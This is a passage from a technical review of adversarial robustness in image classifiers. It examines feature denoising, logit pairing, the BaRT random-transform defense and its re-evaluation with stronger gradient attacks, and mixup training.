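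The blocks had no such effect in ordinary training. Clean accuracy was 78.9% without them and 79.1% with them, a difference within the variation between training runs. Xie and colleagues took this as a sign that the blocks are especially useful when a network must resist attacks. They reported only clean accuracy for the ordinarily trained networks, so these results do not show whether the blocks protect a network without adversarial training.

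Adversarial training is hard enough that any extra layers might help, so Xie and colleagues built a "null" block that kept the 1×1 convolution and the skip connection but had no filter. It had the same number of parameters as the blocks with mean, median or dot-product filters. Under white-box attacks of up to 100 steps, every kind of denoising block beat both the null block and four additional standard ResNet blocks. The Gaussian version was only slightly better than the dot-product version.

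A second comparison used the transfer test that had reduced the guided denoiser's accuracy to 0.04%. The test counts a picture as correctly classified only if the network withstands all five attacks on it.

| Network, with adversarial training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 43.1% |
| With four null blocks | 44.1% |
| With four local filters (mean, median or bilateral) | 43.6–44.4% |
| With four non-local blocks, dot product | 46.2% |
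| With four non-local blocks, Gaussian | 46.4% |
| With a Gaussian block after every residual block | 49.5% |

Against these attacks, the local filters did no better than the null block, so only non-local averaging clearly helped. The null block alone accounts for 1 of the 3.3 points gained with four Gaussian blocks.

The filter also depends on the rest of the block. When Xie and colleagues removed the 1×1 convolution, accuracy fell from 45.5% to 36.8% against a 100-step attack. Against a 10-step attack, it fell from 55.7% to 52.1%, slightly below the accuracy of the network with no denoising blocks. Without the skip connection, the network failed to train. They concluded that denoising the features is not sufficient by itself.

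"Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness" contrasts its results with those of pixel denoisers, which white-box attackers had circumvented, and suggests that denoising the features makes a network harder to fool. The difference probably has more to do with the training than with where the denoising happens. The pixel denoisers were placed in front of classifiers that had not been trained against attacks on the whole system, and a ResNet-152 with adversarial training but no denoising layers also withstood white-box attacks.

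### The comparison with adversarial logit pairing

Before feature denoising, the best published ImageNet result under a 10-step white-box attack was 27.9%, from the adversarial logit pairing of Kannan and colleagues. Their method adds a penalty to the loss of adversarial training:

loss + λ · (1/m) · Σᵢ D( f(xᵢ), f(x̃ᵢ) )

Here x̃ᵢ is the attacked version of picture xᵢ, m is the number of pictures in the batch, and D measures the distance between the two sets of logits. The penalty pushes the network to give nearly the same class scores to both versions of a picture. Adversarial training alone reached only 3.9% in the paper's tests, so the pairing seemed to add 24 points.

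The 27.9% baseline was weak. Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 on adversarial images without logit pairing or denoising blocks, and it kept 49.7% accuracy under a 10-step attack. Kannan and colleagues had used a different network and included clean images in the training, and no experiment isolated which difference mattered most. The rise from 27.9% to 55.7% therefore comes mainly from better adversarial training, and the denoising blocks account for only the last three percentage points.

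Later testing did not confirm the 27.9% accuracy either. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reports running PGD for up to 1,000 steps on a model that the designers had released. The attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the attacker's chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. The designers accepted the result but replied that the figures in their paper came from other, unreleased models.

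*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested another released model, adapted to the smaller Tiny ImageNet dataset. Its accuracy fell from 31.8% to 3.6% under an attack with 400 steps and 100 random starting points. Adding logit pairing to a network trained only on attacked pictures raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 16.3% to 16.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 41.2% to 37.0%.

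Both groups found that logit pairing can make the loss surface bumpy, so that PGD needs more steps or more starting points to find adversarial examples that still exist. The 2,000-step test of feature denoising was a direct check for this problem. Accuracy fell by 13 points between 10 and 2,000 steps, but Xie and colleagues found that the attack gained little in the second 1,000 steps.

### First place in the 2018 competition

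The Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) 2018, which succeeded the 2017 contest, had a much stricter scoring rule. Each defense faced 48 attacks submitted by other teams, on a secret set of pictures similar to ImageNet and at a budget of 32. A picture counted only if the defense classified all 48 attacked versions correctly. If each attack independently fooled a defense on 5% of the pictures, the defense would score 0.95⁴⁸, or less than 9%. It would have scored 95% under the 2017 rule, which averaged over the attacks.

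The entry based on feature denoising won with 50.6%. The runner-up had 40.8%, and every other team was below 10%. The winning network was a ResNeXt-101 with a denoising block after every residual block. The entry used a single network and a single crop of each picture.

The contest is good evidence that the whole system resisted attacks by people who did not have the network, but weak evidence that the blocks helped, since no version of the same network without them competed. In white-box tests, the winner was no stronger than the ResNet-152. Its accuracy fell from 56.0% under 10 steps of PGD to 40.4% under 100, about five points below the ResNet-152 with four blocks.

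### Attacks without a target

All the white-box results for feature denoising come from attacks with a random target class, which are easier to resist than untargeted attacks. The difference matters a lot on ImageNet, where most of the 999 wrong classes are unrelated to the image.

Xie et al. tested this way, following Kannan et al. and Athalye et al. But Engstrom et al., whose team included Athalye, objected that the recommendation was meant for judging attacks, not for showing that a defense is secure.

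Qin, Martens and colleagues at DeepMind and Google (2019) ran the missing test in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, attacking networks with and without denoising blocks using 200 steps and 20 random starting points per image. They used the published networks for perturbations of up to 16/255 and trained their own versions of both for perturbations of up to 4/255. Their table also includes their own method, local linearity regularization, which penalizes a network during training when its loss is sharply curved near a training image.

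| ResNet-152 | ε | Clean | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Random target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 16/255 | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| With denoising blocks | 16/255 | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| Local linearity | 16/255 | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |
| Adversarial training | 4/255 | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| With denoising blocks | 4/255 | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| Local linearity | 4/255 | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |

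At 16/255, the denoising network kept 7.5% accuracy under the untargeted attack, compared with 42.6% under 2,000 steps toward random targets. The difference between the two kinds of attack is even clearer at 4/255, where the targeted attack almost never reached its target but the untargeted one lowered accuracy by about 30 points.

The denoising blocks made no reliable difference in this test. Qin and colleagues used only 1,000 images, so the 1.2-point gain at 16/255 amounts to 12 images and the 0.8-point loss at 4/255 to eight, and either could be chance. The 4/255 comparison also depends on how well they reproduced the denoising network, and they used a smoother activation function than the standard one. Still, their change to the training loss gained more than seven points at 4/255, which is much less likely to be chance.

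The very low accuracies at 16/255 may partly reflect an unreasonably large perturbation budget. Qin and colleagues argue that a perturbation of this size visibly changes the image, and suggest that it is too large for a meaningful test on ImageNet. In their example, the attack erased the curb beside a bobsled track and added faint images to the white background. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) reports that most researchers had moved to untargeted attacks at 4/255 by 2022, and describes this setting as harder to defend against than the earlier targeted one.

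The published network still does well against some transfer attacks. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports that its method was less effective against feature denoising, and suggests that a 16/255 perturbation may be too small for a network adversarially trained at that budget. Under that explanation, the network's resistance comes from adversarial training rather than the denoising blocks.

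### ImageNet robustness since then

RobustBench now ranks ImageNet classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong networks, all adversarially trained at that budget. The accuracies come from a random sample of 1,000 validation images.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | AutoAttack |
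|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The ResNet-101 results are still close to the 2019 figures for ResNet-152, although the attacks and pictures differ. The other three networks have newer designs but also had longer training and stronger data augmentation, so the table cannot separate the effects of design and training. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that small changes to both matter. Their most notable design change was in the network's first layers, where they replaced the single step that cuts the picture into patches with a series of convolutions.

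Larger networks and more data have raised the record further. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a very large transformer on about a billion web images and beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points. The paper, which Cihang Xie co-wrote, describes the network as "vanilla", meaning a standard design without special additions. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, presented at a 2025 computer vision conference, reports 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack using larger models and synthetic training images.

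None of the four networks in the table has separate denoising blocks, but self-attention in the transformers is very similar. It also forms a softmax-weighted average over positions and adds it to its input through a skip connection. The main difference is that self-attention averages a learned transformation of the features rather than the features themselves, as the denoising block does. This similarity probably does not explain the transformers' robustness, because ConvNeXt-L has no self-attention and scores within about two points of Swin-L.

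Filtering the features has not disappeared altogether. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, add a filter to a network that has already gone through adversarial training. For each channel they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training set. The filter then replaces every value a within a small distance of the mean:

a′ = μ if |a − μ| ≤ α · σ, and a′ = a otherwise

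The setting α controls how much the filter blocks. The filter targets small variations around the mean, which are thought to carry little information for the classifier but to be useful to an attacker. On Swin-L, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 59.56% to 62.12% and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The table above lists the unfiltered Swin-L at 62.3%, so differences this small are not meaningful between results from different image samples. The filter does not bring the same benefit to a network with ordinary training.

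The 2.6-point gain is close to the denoising blocks' gain in their original tests, but there is more reason to doubt it. The filter's derivative is zero inside the blocked range, as with rounding, and AutoAttack does not include BPDA. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the filter masks gradients, but they report that it also helped against attacks that do not use the network's gradients, and that an adaptive attack reduced robust accuracy only slightly.

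## The Barrage of Random Transforms

EOT broke random resizing and padding even though that defense had 12,528 possible patterns. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) tried far more randomness in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*. Their defense, BaRT, applies up to ten successive transformations to each image, drawn from a pool of 25, in random order and with random settings. They reported that it resisted PGD on ImageNet even after accounting for obfuscated gradients, with up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work.

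### How the barrage works

The 25 transforms fall into ten groups, listed in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Four remove detail: color precision reduction, JPEG compression, denoising, and an FFT perturbation, which splits the picture into waves and deletes some at random. Two move pixels, by zooming in or swirling the picture around a point. The other four add noise or change the contrast, color space or mix of gray.

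For each picture, the defense picks k of the n transforms and a random order π, then computes

f( t_π(1)( t_π(2)( … t_π(k)(x) … ) ) )

BaRT also randomizes each transform's settings, such as the JPEG quality or the number of color levels. The classifier is trained on images transformed in the same way, so BaRT, unlike resizing and padding, needs a retrained network.

There are n!/(n − k)! ordered selections. For n = 25 and k = 5 that is

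25 · 24 · 23 · 22 · 21 = 6,375,600

and for k = 10 it is about 11.9 trillion, before counting the settings. An attacker could never try them all, but EOT needs only a sample. The precision of its estimate depends on how many draws the attacker takes and how much they disagree. The number of possible draws hardly matters, just as a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. So BaRT's huge count protects it only if different draws give very different gradients.

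### Many weak defenses

There was already evidence against combining weak defenses. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) attacked three combinations with full knowledge of each. One was feature squeezing, which runs the classifier on the original picture, a copy with fewer color levels and a copy smoothed with a median filter, then flags the picture if the three outputs differ too much.

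He and colleagues first tested the components separately. On CIFAR-10, reducing the colors to 3 bits increased the average ℓ2 length of a successful perturbation from 0.214 to 0.945, which was still too small to notice. The median filter gave no protection, with an average of 0.205. The combined detector was not much stronger than color reduction alone. The other two systems, an ensemble of specialized networks and a set of three unrelated detectors, also failed. He and colleagues found that their adversarial examples for one defense often worked against another, which may explain why adding defenses helped so little.

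NVIDIA, whose computers ran the experiments, describes the project in a post titled *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*. The post interprets the earlier failures as applying to combinations of up to three defenses. The team confirmed that it could defeat each of its transforms individually every time, but it hoped that no single small perturbation would survive dozens of them in random combinations.

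*ATHENA* (2020) also argued for using many transformations, because it found that two or three were rarely enough against every kind of attack. It trains a separate classifier for each transformation and combines their outputs with a vote or similar rule, whereas BaRT chains transformations in front of one classifier.

The 2017 result did not settle whether BaRT would work, which had to be tested directly. Unlike BaRT, feature squeezing always transforms a given image the same way, and all three systems were detectors, which an attacker beats by avoiding an alarm. But the result also gave no reason to think that ten transforms would succeed where three had failed.

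### The original evaluation

Raff and colleagues attacked BaRT with PGD, averaging the gradient over 10 or 40 random draws of the transforms at each step. NVIDIA describes 40 as far more than anyone had used before. The attack also used BPDA because some of the transforms have no useful gradient.

The substitute for each transform was a small network trained to imitate it. As Sitawarin and colleagues write the training problem, the substitute t̃ with weights φ minimizes

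Σᵢ E ‖ t̃_φ(xᵢ; θ) − t(xᵢ; θ) ‖₂

over many pictures xᵢ and random settings θ. The network has six convolutional layers. Its input consists of the picture's three color channels, two channels with the coordinates of each pixel, and one channel for each setting of the transform. It therefore knows which settings it has to imitate.

NVIDIA reports these ImageNet results. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the network's best guess is the true label, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the true label is among its five best guesses.

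| Network | Clean, top-1 | Attacked, top-1 | Attacked, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 78% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 78% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 5 transforms | 65% | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 10 transforms | 65% | 36% | 57% |

The "24 times" figure is 36 divided by 1.5. The improvement in top-5 accuracy is about tenfold. BaRT's clean accuracy is also 11 points lower than the plain ResNet-50's.

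NVIDIA's table gives no perturbation budget. In their abstract, Raff and colleagues say only that BaRT remained effective up to ε = 32 brightness steps. They call this size previously untested, but Xie and colleagues had used it a few months earlier for transfer attacks on feature denoising. The 0.7% for the ordinary Inception v3 matches a result Kannan and colleagues published for a budget of about 16/255, so the two Inception rows probably come from tests at that size.

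The adversarially trained Inception v3 was a weak baseline for 2019. The BaRT paper cites a 2017 study to support its claim that adversarial training does not seem to scale to ImageNet. But Xie and colleagues had already adversarially trained a ResNet-152 without denoising blocks that kept 39.2% accuracy under 2,000 steps of PGD with a maximum perturbation of 16/256. BaRT's 36% would not be an improvement over that network.

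That comparison is too harsh on BaRT, because the attacks on the ResNet-152 aimed at random target classes, whereas the 36% was presumably measured under an untargeted attack. NVIDIA reports targeted attacks separately. Qin and colleagues reduced an adversarially trained ResNet-152 to 6.3% accuracy with an untargeted attack at 16/255. If BaRT had kept 36% under such an attack, it would have been a large advance.

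NVIDIA also stresses that ten transforms reduced the success rate of targeted attacks to 0%, and that running all the attacks took almost a year of computing time on DGX machines, its multi-GPU servers, while the defense needed a few hundred milliseconds per picture. The post compares this to cryptography, where it is enough that an attack would take too much computation to attempt. The analogy is weak because breaking a good cipher becomes exponentially harder as the key gets longer, while the computation EOT needs grows only in proportion to the number of draws. The year of computing also covered the whole set of experiments, and an attacker may need to fool the system on just one picture.

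Some of BaRT's results should have raised suspicion. Accuracy under attack fell only slightly as the budget grew, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* counts in BaRT's favor but Athalye and colleagues list as a sign of a weak attack. Doubling the number of transforms also more than doubled robust accuracy without changing clean accuracy, which is odd. The longer chain may have disrupted the attacker's gradient estimates more than the perturbation itself.

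### Exact gradients instead of trained substitutes

Three years later, Sitawarin and colleagues tested this possibility. They rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 and ten transforms per draw. Every attack ran for 40 steps of PGD with EOT at 16/255, and the attacks differed only in how the gradient passed back through the transforms. One version of the defense drew from 26 transforms, nearly the full set, and the other from only the 21 that are differentiable.

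| Gradient used for the transforms | Accuracy, 26 transforms | Accuracy, 21 differentiable transforms |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained substitutes for most | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity function | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, trained substitutes elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact throughout | – | 26.1% |

The attack used in the original evaluation was the least effective. Treating every transform as if it left the image unchanged requires no training, and on the larger dataset it lowered accuracy by 16 points more than the original attack did. Using the true gradients wherever they exist cut accuracy from 52% to 25%. Most of the transforms had usable gradients, which the original attack had replaced with poor approximations.

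The substitute networks' receptive fields are too small to reproduce transforms that move pixels far. Each of the first five layers combines pixels up to two positions apart and the last combines neighbors, so an output pixel depends only on input pixels within 5 · 2 + 1 = 11 positions. Suppose the transform crops the top left quarter of a 224-by-224 picture and enlarges it to full size. The output pixel in column 200 then comes from column 100 of the input, well beyond that limit. Only output pixels in the top left 22-by-22 corner, about 1% of the picture, have their source within 11 positions. The coordinate channels give the network each pixel's position, but not the contents of the picture 100 columns away. In a published example, the substitute for cropping produces a picture that clearly differs from the real crop.

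Sitawarin and colleagues suggest three further causes. Training may have stopped at a poor solution. The substitutes learned from unaltered images, but during an attack they receive images that other transforms have already altered. The chain rule also multiplies the derivatives of all ten steps, so one bad approximation can make the whole gradient inaccurate.

The reasoning behind the method also has a gap, because a substitute can have nearly the same output as a transform but a very different gradient. NVIDIA argues in its post that if the outputs are close, the gradients should be close too. But the function x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, and its derivative ranges from −9 to 11, while the derivative of x is always 1. The substitutes' outputs were not especially close to the transforms' either. Sitawarin and colleagues report mean squared errors below 0.01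 per pixel, which allows a typical error of up to 0.1, more than the attacker's entire budget of 0.063.

### Gradients that disagree

Exact gradients remove the error from the substitutes but leave the randomness. To study that separately, Sitawarin and colleagues built the strongest defense they could from differentiable transforms. They started with 33 types and replaced the rounding in JPEG compression and color reduction with a smooth function,

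round(x) + (x − round(x))³

The defense itself used this version, so the attacker needed no substitute. They then tuned the strength of the transforms, or the probability of applying them, by Bayesian optimization, a search method that uses earlier results to choose which settings to try next. Each trial required training a network and attacking it. In the final defense for Imagenette, each draw used 14 transforms from 18 types, and the predicted class probabilities were averaged over 20 draws.

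Their explanation of what makes such a defense hard to attack is the variance of the gradient. Let h(δ; θ) be the attacker's objective for perturbation δ under one draw θ, and H(δ) its average over all draws. The attacker wants to climb H but can only compute gradients of h. The variance measures how far these stray from the true direction:

E ‖ ∇h(δ; θ) − ∇H(δ) ‖² ≤ σ²

For a smooth, convex problem, the error of stochastic gradient descent after T steps is of the order of

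1/T + σ/√T

When σ is large, the second term dominates, and halving it takes four times as many steps. Averaging n independent draws at each step divides σ by √n, which turns the second term into σ/√(nT). More draws and more steps then help equally, and reducing the variation between draws helps most. An attack on a neural network is not a convex problem, so the formula is only a guide, but in the experiments the stronger attacks had lower variance.

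Gradients from different random draws disagreed almost as much as they could. Sitawarin and colleagues kept only the sign of each gradient entry, +1 or −1, so an entry's variance across draws is at most 1, which occurs when the draws are evenly split. For standard EOT, the variance was 0.97. If all pixel values behaved alike, a single draw would match the majority sign at about 59% of them, compared with 50% by chance.

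BaRT puts the transforms in a different order for every draw, and standard EOT does the same. When the attack instead used the same transforms in the same order for all the draws within a step, the variance fell from 0.97 to 0.94 and accuracy fell from 70.8% to 51.4%. Fixing the order biases each step's estimate toward that order, but the next step uses a different one. It also saved time because the program could process all the draws together.

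### A stronger attack

The complete attack of Sitawarin and colleagues adds three changes, each of which makes the steps more consistent.

The first is the loss. Standard EOT computes the cross-entropy for each draw and averages the results. The new attack averages the logits over the draws to get F, and then maximizes the margin by which a wrong class beats the true class y:

max over j ≠ y of F_j − F_y

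With the margin on logits, every draw pushes toward the same wrong class, whereas with separate cross-entropy losses each draw can push toward a different one. Cross-entropy also gives almost no gradient for a draw that the network classifies correctly with high confidence, so a few uncertain draws can dominate the average, which probably adds to the noise. The margin gives all draws equal weight.

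Another change to the attack is the skip gradient method, a technique from transfer attacks. It applies here because each draw of the random transforms acts like a separate network in a huge ensemble, and the attacker wants a perturbation computed on some of these networks to fool the others. Each block of a ResNet computes x + r(x), where the skip connection supplies the x. During the backward pass, the method multiplies the gradient through r by a constant, here 0.5, which gives more relative weight to the gradient through the skip connections. Of the four transfer techniques tested, only this one helped in every setting.

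The last change is momentum. With a momentum constant of 0.9, the attack in effect sums roughly the last ten gradients. At ten draws per step, that brings about 100 draws into every step at no extra cost. The best constant varied from one defense to another, so they used aggregated momentum (AggMo), which keeps B running sums with different constants μ:

v_b ← μ_b · v_b + sign(G)

x ← x + (γ/B) · Σ v_b

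Here G is the gradient estimate and γ is the step size. They used B = 6 and found that any value from 4 upward worked about equally well.

| Attack on the tuned defense, Imagenette, ε = 16/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% |
| Standard EOT | 70.8% |
| Standard EOT with one order per step | 51.4% |
| Margin loss and skip gradients, no momentum | 51% |
| Aggregated momentum alone | 23% |
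| All three changes | 6.3% |

Momentum accounted for most of the attack's improvement. It is harder to judge how much the margin loss and skip gradients contributed, because every attack except standard EOT also kept the order fixed within a step, and that change alone lowered accuracy under standard EOT to 51%. But they clearly helped once momentum was in place, together lowering accuracy from 23% to 6%.

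Taking more draws did not substantially improve standard EOT. In a comparison with 200 steps, it left 74.8% accuracy with 5 draws per step, 74.5% with 10 and 76.1% with 20. With the same numbers of draws, the attack with margin loss and skip gradients left 66.9%, 62.6% and 59.6%. The 40 draws in the original evaluation of BaRT were therefore much weaker evidence than they seemed.

### AutoAttack on random transforms

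AutoAttack, the usual tool for such tests, did even worse than standard EOT. Sitawarin and colleagues combined its standard version with averaging over ten draws of the random transforms. When they classified the resulting images again, accuracy had fallen by less than four percentage points, partly because AutoAttack stops early.

The result changed little when a single misclassification at any time during the attack counted as a success. Under this more generous scoring, 77.3% of the pictures were never misclassified in any of AutoAttack's four parts. The defense made mistakes on 11% of the pictures even without an attack, so AutoAttack added at most about 12 percentage points of error.

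AutoAttack's version for random defenses, which averages over 20 draws, was even weaker. It left 83.8% accuracy by the generous count. On fresh draws, the defense classified 88.6% of the attack's images correctly, practically the same as with no attack. An evaluator who relied on AutoAttack alone would have concluded that the defense was nearly perfect.

### Which transforms helped

Sitawarin and colleagues also built defenses from one group of transforms at a time to see what each group contributed. They attacked these defenses for 200 steps with 20 draws per step.

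| Transforms used | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 80.9% | 8.4% |
| Lossy compression | 83.6% | 3.6% |
| Geometric | 88.4% | 0.8% |
| Blur | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Color space | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Edge detection | 97.6% | 0.0% |
| Stylization (sharpening, gamma and similar) | 98.3% | 0.0% |

The groups that gave any protection also lowered clean accuracy the most. Sitawarin and colleagues expect a longer attack to reduce these groups' protection to zero as well.

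Combining many weak defenses made the attack much slower but did not produce a strong defense. The full combination kept 59.6% accuracy under a 200-step attack with the same loss and number of draws but a less effective optimizer, and no single group of transforms came close to that. A better attack with more steps still found adversarial examples for nearly every picture.

### Small pictures and adversarial training

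The same kind of defense was more robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The tuned version had 81.1% accuracy on clean images, 61.1% under AutoAttack, 33.8% under standard EOT and 29.9% under the full attack, so the new techniques lowered accuracy by only about four points more than standard EOT. Sitawarin and colleagues note that some transforms work poorly on low-resolution images, which may limit how much disagreement a defender can create while keeping the object recognizable.

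They also trained the defense on adversarial examples, using 50 steps of their own attack for each batch, five times the usual number. The table compares the results with those of two deterministic networks, one trained with Mądry and colleagues' method and the other with TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training.

| Defense | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
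|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 78.3% | 37.1% | 81.9% | 45.3% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 33.2% | 81.3% | 46.9% |
| Random transforms | 89.0% | 6.3% | 81.1% | 29.9% |
| Random transforms with adversarial training | 88.8% | 8.7% | 80.7% | 41.3% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training added 11 points of robust accuracy, but the network was still less robust than either network without random transforms. On Imagenette, it added just over two points. The attack on Imagenette needs more than 1,000 steps before its success levels off, so the 50 steps used in training produced weak adversarial examples, and the network learned to resist only those. Training with 1,000 steps might work, but it required too much computation for Sitawarin and colleagues to try.

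The noisy gradients thus hinder the defender as well as the attacker, because adversarial training has to generate adversarial examples for every batch. Guo and colleagues had recommended random, non-differentiable transformations, but Sitawarin and colleagues recommend making them differentiable so that the defense can be tested reliably and adversarial training is possible.

### How far the re-test reaches

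Raff and colleagues helped with implementation details but could not release their code or network weights, so the 2022 experiments tested a reconstruction. It left out several of the original transforms. Seam carving was patented, the published implementation of another transform was incomplete, and a third was too slow.

The 6% accuracy comes from the tuned, fully differentiable defense, not from BaRT itself. The reconstruction of BaRT kept 25% accuracy under a 40-step attack. Sitawarin and colleagues did not publish a result for the full attack on that reconstruction. Its accuracy would very likely be lower than 25%, since the same changes to the attack removed most of the remaining accuracy from a defense tuned for robustness.

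They also lacked the computing power for a thorough study on ImageNet. Using only ten classes probably favors the defense, because untargeted attacks are easier on the full dataset. But the re-test's results are not directly comparable with the original 36%, which came from a different dataset and possibly a different budget.

Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, objected that the new attack requires differentiable transforms, which BaRT does not have throughout. They kept the non-differentiable ones and attacked with EOT and ordinary momentum. On CIFAR-10 at 0.031, accuracy depended strongly on the number of transforms:

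| Transforms per picture | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 95.3% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 92.5% | 43.5% |

The 43.5% accuracy in the last row probably overstates BaRT's robustness. The attack took the gradient with respect to the transformed image and applied it directly to the original, as if every transform were the identity function. After a swirl or a zoom, the gradient is applied to the wrong pixels, and the mismatch grows with every transform in the chain. On Imagenette, accuracy was 11 points higher when the attack used this approximation than when it used exact gradients. In another comparison in the same paper, one attack left only 23.2% accuracy with ten transforms.

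On Tiny ImageNet, Rathbun and colleagues found that BaRT with five transforms had 11% accuracy. None of the other single defenses they tried on that dataset scored higher.

In 2023, after the re-test, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* still ranked BaRT among the best defenses available, based on the original figures.

### Later variants

Designers continue to propose random transforms, often with the same arguments. *MOAT* (2026) protects vision transformers against attacks that make them waste computation. It resizes the picture by a random factor and rounds its values. The paper argues that an attacker would need EOT, which is computationally expensive, to deal with the resizing, and that rounding makes gradients unreliable. EOT and BPDA overcame both obstacles in 2018, so the argument is only about how much computation an attack requires. That may be enough for a lightweight filter, but it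 gives little reason to expect robustness against a determined attacker.

BaRT made its transforms as varied as possible. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) uses much gentler transforms and depends on being able to undo them. It shifts the image by whole pixels and combines the network's internal features from the shifted copies. Rotations also improved robustness over an undefended network, but less than shifts did, because rotating an image requires estimating values between the original pixels, and the features then line up less well.

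Amira Guesmi and Muhammad Shafique went further in BaRT's direction with a 2025 defense called *DRIFT*, which has nothing to do with the attack on robots of the same name. They argue that earlier random defenses failed because the gradients from different draws still agreed too much. They measure this agreement between two filters by the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients g₁ and g₂:

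Γ = ( g₁ · g₂ / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖) )²

Guesmi and Shafique's defense trains four small filters in front of a fixed classifier and penalizes gradients that point in similar directions. The filters are differentiable, so an attacker can compute gradients through them without substitutes. On full ImageNet at 4/255, they report that BaRT lowers clean accuracy considerably, while their filters preserve it. Against an attacker unaware of the defense, a ResNet-v2 with the filters kept 74.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. They also report better results than earlier defenses under adaptive attacks.

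Their theoretical argument covers only a perturbation computed on one filter and tried on the others. An attacker who knows all four filters can compute the exact average of their gradients. Suppose the four gradients have equal length and are at right angles, so that Γ is zero for every pair. To a first approximation, an ℓ2 step along their sum then still raises each filter's loss half as fast as a step designed for that filter alone. Disagreement among the gradients can protect much more when the attacker must estimate the average from a few noisy draws, as with BaRT, but a better optimizer can remove that extra protection.

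## Mixing the input with other images

Whereas BaRT and its successors alter an image with filters, shifts and noise, mixup inference blends it separately with each of several other images. The network classifies each blend, and the defense averages the results. An ordinary network classifies such blends poorly, so the defense uses one trained on them.

### Training on blended images

The training method came first. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, blend two random training images and their labels in the same proportion:

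x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

If xᵢ shows a cat, xⱼ shows a dog and λ = 0.7, the target output is 70% cat and 30% dog. The program draws a new λ for each batch of images from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With a small α, most values are near 0 or 1, so most blends look almost like a single image.

Mixup changes the target label linearly as one image fades into the other. This pushes the network toward near-linear behavior between training examples, which ordinary training does not constrain. On blends of CIFAR-10 training images, the mixup network was less likely to predict a class that matched neither image, and its gradients with respect to the input were smaller. On ordinary test images, mixup reduced a ResNet-18's error from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100. The idea spread widely, and *A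 Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 70 training methods that combine examples.

Smaller gradients should make a network harder to attack. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues tested this with ResNet-101 networks on ImageNet, allowing a change of 4 brightness steps per pixel. Converted from error rates to accuracies, their results were:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Mixup training |
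|---|---|---|
| FGSM, white-box | 9.3% | 24.8% |
| Ten-step FGSM, white-box | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| FGSM, transfer | 43.0% | 54.0% |
| Ten-step FGSM, transfer | 42.7% | 59.1% |

Mixup training helped against single-step attacks and against perturbations computed on another network, but it gave almost no protection against ten-step attacks computed on the network itself.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, offer an explanation. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, they approximate both the mixup loss and the loss under attack to second order. They then prove that, under certain conditions, the first is at least as large as the second for every perturbation up to a certain size. Lowering the mixup loss therefore also lowers the loss under small attacks. In ℓ∞ terms, the size is

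ε = R · c · E[1 − λ]

Here c is a lower bound on the typical size of a picture's values, and R is the smallest absolute cosine of the angle between the weights and any training picture. The average of 1 − λ is taken over an adjusted distribution that favors larger λ, and is 1/3 when α = 1. With α = 1, c = 0.5 and R = 0.05, ε would be about 0.008, or two brightness steps. The paper extends the argument to some neural networks, but leaves open whether mixup can help against larger, multi-step attacks.

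### Blending at test time

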